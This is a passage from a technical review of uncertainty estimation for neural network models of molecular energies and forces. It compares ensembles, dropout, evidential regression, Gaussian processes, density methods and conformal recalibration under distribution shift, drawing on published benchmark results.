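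Tolloso and colleagues provide the closest test for message-passing ensembles. They applied isotonic regression to their ensembles of ten, using only validation structures similar to the training data. Their version of the ENCE compares variances instead of their square roots, so the values are not comparable with Busk and colleagues'. For the total variance they found:

| Test structures | Coupled cluster only, before | Coupled cluster only, after | DFT first, before | DFT first, after |
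|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-energy shapes | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.15 |
| New molecules | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| High-energy shapes | 1.64 | 6.42 | 2.97 | 8.11 |

Recalibration worked on familiar structures, had mixed effects on new molecules and made the uncertainties for high-energy shapes much worse. For those shapes, the ENCE of 8.11 after recalibration means that the squared error is roughly nine times the predicted variance, so the uncertainties are about three times too small, compared with about two times before recalibration.

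Tolloso and colleagues attribute this failure to the limited range of the calibration errors. Their isotonic regression extends its last step, so no high-energy shape can get a variance above the highest value fitted on the validation structures. The ranking hardly changed, as expected.

The spread alone did better on new molecules, where recalibration lowered its ENCE from 2.02 to 0.44 without DFT training and from 1.49 to 0.35 with it. On high-energy shapes, its ENCE stayed near 10 even after recalibration. So a correction learned on familiar molecules can carry over to moderately new ones, but it fails when errors exceed those in the calibration set.

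Recalibration fails under severe shift in some studies, but *Bayesian E(3)-Equivariant Interatomic Potential with Iterative Restratification of Many-body Message Passing* (2025) reports that it brought particularly large improvements there for most of its boron nitride models. In one example, nine of ten samples fell within the 90% interval after recalibration. Ten samples are too few to establish 90% coverage, because nine or more would still fall inside about 15% of the time if the true coverage were only 70%.

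### Weighting the calibration molecules

Standard conformal prediction assumes that the calibration molecules and the new one are exchangeable. In *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) relax this assumption to let the mix of inputs change, as long as the distribution of the true value for a given input stays the same. If we know how much more or less common each kind of input is in the new data, we can weight the calibration errors to match.

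Let $w(x)$ be the probability of molecule $x$ in the new data divided by its probability in the calibration data. For a new molecule $x$, each of the $N$ calibration molecules gets the share

$$p_i=\frac{w(x_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}w(x_j)+w(x)}$$

As before, we sort the ratios of error to uncertainty, but now $\hat q$ is the smallest ratio at which the cumulative share reaches $1-\alpha$. The new molecule also has a share, $w(x)$ divided by the same sum. We don't know its error, so we treat its ratio as infinite.

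Suppose that heavy molecules make up 10% of 10,000 calibration molecules but 50% of the new data. Each heavy molecule then has a weight of 5 and each light one a weight of 0.56. The guarantee of at least 90% coverage holds again for the new mix, but the result now depends mostly on 1,000 heavy molecules. A common estimate of the effective sample size is

$$\hat n=\frac{\big(\sum_i w(x_i)\big)^2}{\sum_i w(x_i)^2}$$

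which is 3,600 in this example. With fewer effective molecules, coverage varies more from one calibration set to another.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on measurements of noise from aircraft wings, repeating the experiment 5,000 times. Ordinary 90% intervals covered 90.2% of unshifted test points but only 82.2% after the researchers changed the mix of inputs. With the correct weights, coverage rose to 90.8%.

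Users normally have to estimate the weights, and then the exact guarantee no longer holds. One approach is to train a classifier to distinguish calibration molecules from new ones and convert its probabilities into weights. This requires the structures of many new molecules but not their energies.

Large weights also make it harder to guarantee coverage for a particular calibration set, rather than on average over many. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example in which one group of inputs has a weight of 21 and all others about 0.99. A bound based only on the largest weight divides the size of the calibration set by 21, but the effective sample size falls by less than a fifth because the heavily weighted group is tiny.

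### Weights cannot replace missing molecules

Weighting requires that every kind of molecule in the new data have some chance of appearing in the calibration data. If the calibration set contains no hydroperoxides, for example, there are no hydroperoxide errors to weight more heavily. If the new molecule's share of the total weight exceeds $\alpha$, the calibration molecules' shares add up to less than $1-\alpha$ and the interval is infinitely wide. With 10,000 calibration molecules of average weight 1 and a target coverage of 90%, this happens when the new molecule's weight exceeds about 1,100.

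The change from QM9 to PC9 also breaks the other assumption, that a molecule has the same energy in both datasets. Reweighting molecules therefore can't correct errors measured against the wrong energies.

Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun (2026), in *KMM-CP*, tested weighting on five classification tasks with AttentiveFP, a message-passing network. They used the 15% of molecules farthest from the centre of each dataset for testing. Their method chooses weights, capped at 30, that make the average features of the calibration molecules match those of the test molecules. An extended version also rejects the half of the test molecules that the calibration data represent worst. The table shows the average gap between stated and observed coverage when they calibrated on a single class, such as non-toxic molecules:

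| Task | Random split | Distant molecules, no weights | Distant molecules, weights | Weights, half rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenicity (AMES) | 0.012 | 0.084 | 0.079 | 0.072 |
| Toxicity (Tox21) | 0.025 | 0.437 | 0.057 | 0.020 |
| Entry into the brain | 0.035 | 0.458 | 0.353 | 0.270 |
| Heart toxicity (hERG) | 0.025 | 0.038 | 0.036 | 0.019 |
| Activity against HIV | 0.004 | 0.183 | 0.098 | 0.022 |

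Weighting almost eliminated the gap for Tox21 but helped little for mutagenicity or entry into the brain. Rejecting half the molecules reduced the gap in every task, although the remaining half would probably have been easier even without weights. A chemist would need a reference calculation or experiment for each rejected molecule. These tasks have class labels instead of energies, so the gaps may differ in size on QM9.

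### A few calculations on the new molecules

The more direct remedy is to calculate some reference values for the new molecules and recalibrate on those. Ho and colleagues do this for a change of DFT functional. The network's force error relative to the new functional combines its error relative to the old one with the difference between the two functionals. Recalibrating on data from the new functional accounts for both. Busk and colleagues' calibration on common molecules probably accounted for a change of basis set in the same way.

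For alloys calculated with PBEsol, which is close to the functional used in training, the raw uncertainties identified large errors fairly well, and Ho and colleagues' atom-dependent factor raised the Spearman correlation to 0.625. For organic molecules calculated with a very different functional, most raw uncertainties fell within a narrow range and didn't increase with the errors. A single factor didn't change this, but the atom-dependent factor gave the best correlation of the methods tested.

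Fitting a single scaling factor for energies requires calculations on far fewer molecules than the roughly 21,000 common ones that Busk and colleagues had. If the z-scores are normally distributed, 100 randomly chosen new molecules determine the size of the uncertainties with a standard error of about 7%. Extreme errors make the estimate less precise, and the factor is correct only for the mix of molecules from which the 100 came. Separate factors for hydroperoxides and hemiacetals would each require a similar number of calculations.

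## Do other methods track the error better, or as well for less?

An ensemble's spread misses errors that all members share, and calculating it requires training several networks. Many researchers have therefore looked for an uncertainty estimate that needs only one network. Some take several predictions from the same network, and others have the network output its own uncertainty. A third group measures only how closely a molecule resembles the training data.

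| Method | What the uncertainty measures | Networks to train | Evaluations per molecule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five | disagreement between separately trained networks | 5 | 5 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | disagreement between randomly thinned versions of one network | 1 | 5 to 150 in the studies below |
| Evidential regression | quantities that the network outputs | 1 | 1 |
| Gaussian process on learned features | similarity to reference points | 1 | 1 |
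| Distance or density | how many close matches the training data contain | 1 | 1, plus a search |

### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout sets a randomly chosen fraction $p$ of a network's internal values to zero at every training step, which reduces overfitting. Users normally switch it off for predictions. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on, passes the same molecule through the network many times and uses the variance of the predictions as its uncertainty estimate.

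The size of this variance depends on $p$. Suppose that dropout affects only the last layer, which adds up contributions $c_i$. Each contribution disappears with probability $p$, and dividing the remaining ones by $1-p$ keeps the average the same. The variance is then

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_i c_i^2$$

For the same contributions, a dropout rate of 20% gives about 25 times the variance of a rate of 1%. Training at a different rate also changes the contributions, but no term in the formula measures how much training data the network had for similar molecules. Scalia and colleagues used concrete dropout, a variant that learns the rate $p$ during training, instead of choosing it by hand.

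### Evidential regression

Evidential regression, which Garain and colleagues compared with an ensemble on QM9, needs one network and one evaluation. The network's four outputs are $\gamma$, $\nu$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The prediction is $\gamma$, and the uncertainty has two parts:

$$\text{aleatoric}=\frac{\beta}{\alpha-1},\qquad \text{epistemic}=\frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha-1)}$$

For example, with $\alpha=3$, $\beta=0.0002$ eV² and $\nu=4$, the aleatoric part is 0.0001 eV² and the epistemic part is a quarter of that. Large $\nu$ and $\alpha$ mean a small uncertainty, so the loss includes a penalty $\lambda\,|y-\gamma|\,(2\nu+\alpha)$ that discourages large values where the error is large.

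The result depends strongly on $\lambda$. In *Adapting Evidential Neural Networks to Test-Time Neighbor Fusion Improves Molecular Property Prediction*, raising $\lambda$ from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the coverage of 90% intervals from 53% to 81% for inhibitors of the enzyme CDK2, and from 55% to 69% for QM9's HOMO–LUMO gap. Another weakness is that all four numbers come from the network, as Wollschläger, Gao and colleagues point out in *Uncertainty Estimation for Molecules* (2023). For unfamiliar molecules, these numbers can be as unreliable as the prediction.

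### Gaussian processes and distances

To combine a network with a Gaussian process, researchers replace its last layers. The network turns a molecule into features $x$, and the Gaussian process predicts the energy from them with the variance

$$\sigma^2(x)=k(x,x)-k_x^{\top}\big(K+n^2I\big)^{-1}k_x$$

The function $k$ measures similarity, $k_x$ lists the similarities between the new molecule and the training molecules, $K$ holds the similarities among the training molecules, and $n^2$ is the noise variance. If there is only one training molecule, its label has no noise, and $k(x,x)=1$, then the predictive variance is $1-s^2$, where $s$ is the similarity between the two molecules. This variance is close to 0 for a near copy of the training molecule and 1 for an unrelated molecule.

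With the usual bell-shaped similarity function, the variance can't exceed 1 on this scale, however large the error becomes. A Gaussian process can therefore detect an unfamiliar molecule and still fail to track its error. The training energies don't appear in the formula, so they influence the variance only through the learned features and the settings of $k$. Inverting the matrix takes time proportional to the cube of the number of training molecules, so large datasets require an approximation with fewer reference points.

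Distance methods are simpler. In *Uncertainty Quantification using Neural Networks for Molecular Property Prediction*, Hirschfeld, Swanson and colleagues (2020) averaged a molecule's distance to its eight nearest training molecules, using the features just before the output layer. This distance $U$ is not in units of energy, so they converted it to a variance $aU+b$, fitting $a$ and $b$ on held-out molecules.

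A molecule's distance from the training data, measured in learned features, could reveal some of the errors that ensemble members share. Five networks trained on QM9 might all predict the same wrong energy for a hydroperoxide, but its oxygen–oxygen bond should still be far from anything in the training data if the learned features reflect the difference. However, the distance doesn't show how quickly the error grows as the distance increases.

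### Two early comparisons

Scalia and colleagues used QM9 formation enthalpies to compare an ensemble of 15 networks, a bootstrapped ensemble of 15, and 150 dropout passes through one network. Every network also had a learned variance. For the total variance they found:

| | Dropout | Ensemble | Bootstrapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error of all molecules ÷ error of the most certain, random split | 2.62 | 7.40 | 6.85 |
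| The same, new ring frameworks | 1.75 | 2.88 | 2.86 |
| Area between confidence curve and oracle, random split | 31.7 | 17.0 | 19.1 |
| The same, new ring frameworks | 52.9 | 33.4 | 35.8 |
| ENCE relative to the ensemble's on the random split | 11.6 | 1 | 0.7 |
| The same, new ring frameworks | 20.2 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

Dropout was clearly the worst of the three methods. On the random split, its mean error was 31% higher than the ensemble's and the area between its curves was 86% larger. The higher error would explain only part of the larger area. Bootstrapping was slightly better calibrated but less accurate than the ordinary ensemble. Calibration worsened for all three methods on new ring frameworks, where the predicted uncertainties were too small.

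Scalia and colleagues also tested the two parts of the ensemble's variance separately on QM9. The ENCE of the learned variance was 4.5 times that of the spread, mainly because the learned variance was far too small. The spread also ranked the errors slightly better, and the total variance did best on both measures. So the spread provided much of the useful information about the error, at least with 15 bond-graph networks and plenty of data.

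Hirschfeld and colleagues tested more methods on five datasets: solubility, hydration energy, lipophilicity, a computed logP, and the atomisation energies of QM7, a collection of about 7,000 molecules with up to seven heavy atoms. They used eight random splits and one scaffold split. No method was best throughout, and none ranked errors reliably on every dataset. The variance learned by a single message-passing network had a rank correlation with the error of about 0.65 for the computed logP but only 0.1 for lipophilicity. The network's most certain quarter of predictions had an RMSE 75% below the average for logP, but was less accurate than the rest for lipophilicity.

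Noisy labels may explain the poor result for lipophilicity. Hirschfeld and colleagues put the measurement error at up to about 0.5 log units in a dataset whose values span a narrow range, so even a good uncertainty estimate could not rank the errors well. This explanation doesn't apply to quantum-chemical energies.

For practical use, they recommended training a random forest on the network's learned features and using the variance between its trees. They trained the forest on the validation molecules, whose features and errors are more typical of new molecules than those of the training molecules. The ensemble of 16 networks had no learned variance, and its raw spread consistently underestimated the error. Part of the forest's advantage in calibration probably came from these held-out data.

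### One network against an ensemble

*Single-model uncertainty quantification in neural network potentials* compares ensembles of four or five PaiNN networks with three single-network methods: a learned variance, evidential regression, and a Gaussian mixture. The Gaussian mixture models the training molecules' features as a sum of bell-shaped distributions and gives a high uncertainty where the density is low. All four methods estimate the uncertainty in predicted forces.

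| Dataset | Training data | Test data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| rMD17, ten small molecules | 1,000 snapshots of each | 1,000 others from the same simulations | evidential regression best on most measures, mixture worst |
| Ammonia | 78 geometries up to 5 kcal/mol | 200 geometries up to 100 kcal/mol | ensemble and mixture best, learned variance worst |
| Silica glass | 1,590 structures | 402 with much higher energies and forces | no clear winner, evidential regression arguably worst |

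The mixture came last on familiar geometries but joint first on unfamiliar ones, while the learned variance ranked familiar geometries well but did badly on ammonia. This makes sense because, when training and test geometries come from the same simulation, the training data cover almost all of the test data, so density adds little. A learned variance can still reflect which of these geometries are hard to predict. At 100 kcal/mol, the network has to extrapolate the variance too, whereas a low density directly indicates the lack of data.

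The researchers then used each model's uncertainty to improve that model. Starting from training geometries, they moved the atoms to raise the uncertainty without making the predicted energy implausibly high, ran DFT on the results and retrained. Before this, 50% of ammonia simulations with the ensemble remained stable, compared with 42% for evidential regression, 33% for the mixture and 25% for the learned variance. After two rounds and 40 new geometries, the mixture had gained 52 percentage points, reaching about 85%, and the others had gained 30 to 40 points. But only the ensemble accurately reproduced the energy barrier for turning the molecule inside out.

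The silica simulations also ran longest with the ensemble. These results aren't a clean test of the uncertainty estimates, because averaging several networks also makes the forces more accurate, which makes simulations more stable. On rMD17, the ensemble took about five times as much training time and memory as the single networks.

### Six requirements and a localised kernel

Wollschläger and colleagues list six requirements for uncertainty in models that predict energies and forces. The first three come from physics:

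- *Symmetry*: moving or rotating a molecule must not change its energy or uncertainty.
- *Energy conservation*: the forces must be the derivative of a single energy function.
- *Locality*: for molecules far apart, energies and uncertainties must add up.
- *Accuracy*: estimating the uncertainty must not make the predictions worse.
- *Confidence-awareness*: the uncertainty must rise outside the training domain.
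- *Speed*: the model must remain fast enough for millions of simulation steps.

They judged that an ensemble fails only on speed. To test locality, they placed copies of a molecule 15 Å apart. Each ensemble member repeats its error for every copy, so the standard deviation grows in proportion to the number of copies, as it should. The evidential uncertainty rose too steeply and then stopped rising after three molecules.

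They designed the localised neural kernel to meet all six requirements. It applies a Gaussian process to each atom's learned features and adds up the atoms' energies and variances. (It treats the atoms as independent, which makes the variance rather than the standard deviation proportional to the number of copies.) To compare the methods, they trained DimeNet++, a message-passing network, on the equilibrium geometries in a dataset called QM7-X and measured how well the energy uncertainty detected distorted ones:

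| | Dropout, 20% | Evidential | Localised kernel | Ensemble of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection (AUROC) | 0.511 | 0.587 | 0.803 | 0.947 |
| Mean energy error (eV) | 0.24 | 0.02 | 0.021 | 0.052 |
| Time per molecule (ms) | 229 | 59 | 59 | 274 |
| Networks to train | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The kernel was 4.6 times as fast as the ensemble and much better at detection than the other two methods that need little compute. Wollschläger and colleagues emphasise that evidential regression fell short of a perfect AUROC of 1 by 2.1 times as much as the kernel did. The kernel, however, fell short by 3.7 times as much as the ensemble did.

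For dropout, using forces instead of energies helped almost as much as switching to an ensemble. When Wollschläger and colleagues used the variance of the forces, dropout's AUROC rose from 0.511 to 0.91, and the ensemble's rose to 0.996. The task may be easier with forces because they are close to zero at equilibrium, so any uncertainty that grows with the size of the force will detect distorted molecules. These AUROC values measure how well the uncertainty detects such molecules, but don't show whether it grows as fast as the error.

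### Counting similar atoms

Willimetz and Grajciar (2025), in *A Simple and Scalable Kernel Density Approach for Reliable Uncertainty Quantification*, measure density atom by atom. They compute features for every atom in the training data, usually with the pretrained network MACE-MP-0, and compress them from 256 numbers to 16. For a new atom with features $q$, they find the $k=100$ most similar stored atoms $x_i$ and calculate

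$$\rho(q)=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert q-x_i\rVert^2}{2h^2}\right)$$

where $h$ sets how quickly the similarity falls with distance. A density near 1 means that the atom has many close matches, and a density near 0 means that it has none.

On rMD17, this density had the same Spearman correlation with the force errors as the spread of five MACE networks. This is a good result, since the Gaussian mixture had done poorly on the same benchmark. But the two methods may still pick out different structures, and rMD17 tests only familiar molecules.

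A simulation of a six-atom platinum cluster on a silica layer was a more demanding test. The density of the least familiar atom fell almost to zero when one network in an ensemble diverged from the others. The average density over all atoms stayed near 1, so a measure for the whole structure could have missed the problem. Willimetz and Grajciar note that only one member diverged, so an ensemble without that member might have shown no disagreement.

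They also applied the method to predicted NMR signals of aluminium in three zeolites, which are porous minerals. The mean errors were 0.60, 0.72 and 1.86 ppm at average densities of 0.85, 0.72 and 0.25. Error rose as density fell, as expected, but three materials can't establish how error depends on density. The predictions also came from kernel ridge regression rather than a neural network.

For 228,000 atoms and a store of four million entries, the method took less than a minute, while an ensemble of five took more than seven minutes. The stored features also have to be computed, but only once.

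### Why the order of the methods changes

*Adapting Evidential Neural Networks to Test-Time Neighbor Fusion Improves Molecular Property Prediction* compares dropout with evidential regression on three quantum-chemical datasets. QM8 contains excitation energies. The table gives the share of true values inside intervals meant to contain 90%:

| Dataset | Dropout | Evidential |
|---|---|---|
| QM7, atomisation energy | 18% | 91% |
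| QM8, excitation energy | 72% | 59% |
| QM9, HOMO–LUMO gap | 67% | 55% |

On QM7, the evidential regression network hardly did better than predicting the average energy for every molecule, with an RMSE of 86% of the standard deviation of the labels. Its coverage was excellent, but a nearly constant uncertainty could have given the same result. Dropout had better coverage on QM8 and QM9, where the predictions were accurate.

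The same reversal occurred in detecting new scaffolds. On BACE, dropout reached an AUROC of 0.675, against only 0.445 for evidential regression. On CDK2, evidential regression was ahead, at 0.603 against 0.551. The paper attributes evidential regression's low score on BACE to the new molecules being more uniform than the familiar ones, but dropout's higher score on the same molecules suggests that this can't be the whole explanation.

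The paper also compares evidential regression with ensembles of five models on eight datasets. The ensembles were more accurate on five datasets, while the evidential intervals were closer to 90% coverage on five. The ensembles had no learned variance, and neither method's intervals had been recalibrated, so differences in coverage are little evidence of which uncertainties were more informative.

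Recalibration narrows the gaps between methods in how well the size of their uncertainties matches the size of their errors. In Garain and colleagues' comparison, isotonic regression almost eliminated the calibration errors of both the ensemble and the evidential network. Hirschfeld and colleagues fitted the linear correction $aU+b$ to every method, and many then had similar likelihoods. But for many methods the best fit had $a$ close to zero, which gives all molecules nearly the same variance. Two methods can therefore become equally well calibrated because the correction has removed most of the differences in uncertainty between molecules. For methods that were already well calibrated, the correction sometimes made the likelihood worse.

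A correction of this kind can't improve a poor ranking. Rankings are hard to compare across methods because an ensemble, a dropout network and an evidential network make different predictions with different errors. Distances and densities are easier to compare because researchers can calculate them for any trained network, and so could test a density and a spread against the same ensemble's errors.

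### Large pretrained models

Training five networks is feasible on QM9 but takes a lot of compute for models such as MACE-MP-0, which learn from large databases of materials. A shallow ensemble takes less because only its output layers vary. Willimetz and Grajciar describe one by Bilbrey and colleagues, who retrained the readout of MACE-MP-0 several times with different random starts and different parts of the data.

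Willimetz and Grajciar applied their density to a similar case, a zeolite simulated first with one aluminium atom and one water molecule per unit cell and then with eight of each. The minimum density was clearly lower in the second simulation. This warning is plausible because the training data of MACE-MP-0 include pure silica and pure alumina but no zeolites with such defects. Bilbrey and colleagues' ensemble gave a similar warning. Willimetz and Grajciar did not report MACE-MP-0's errors for the two zeolites, so their result is evidence that the density detects structures unlike the training data, but not that it tracks the error.

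Schmid and colleagues measured errors when they tested shallow ensembles on pretrained networks, and on some unfamiliar datasets the ensembles ranked the errors in reverse. Ho and colleagues' atom-dependent factor also needs only one pretrained network. It improved the ranking in several cases, but calibrating it requires new DFT calculations.

Output-layer ensembles and densities share a weakness because both start from the same pretrained features. If the network computes nearly identical features for two atoms whose surroundings differ in an important way, every output layer will give them nearly the same energy, and if the density is high for one, it will be high for the other. Separately trained networks might learn different features.
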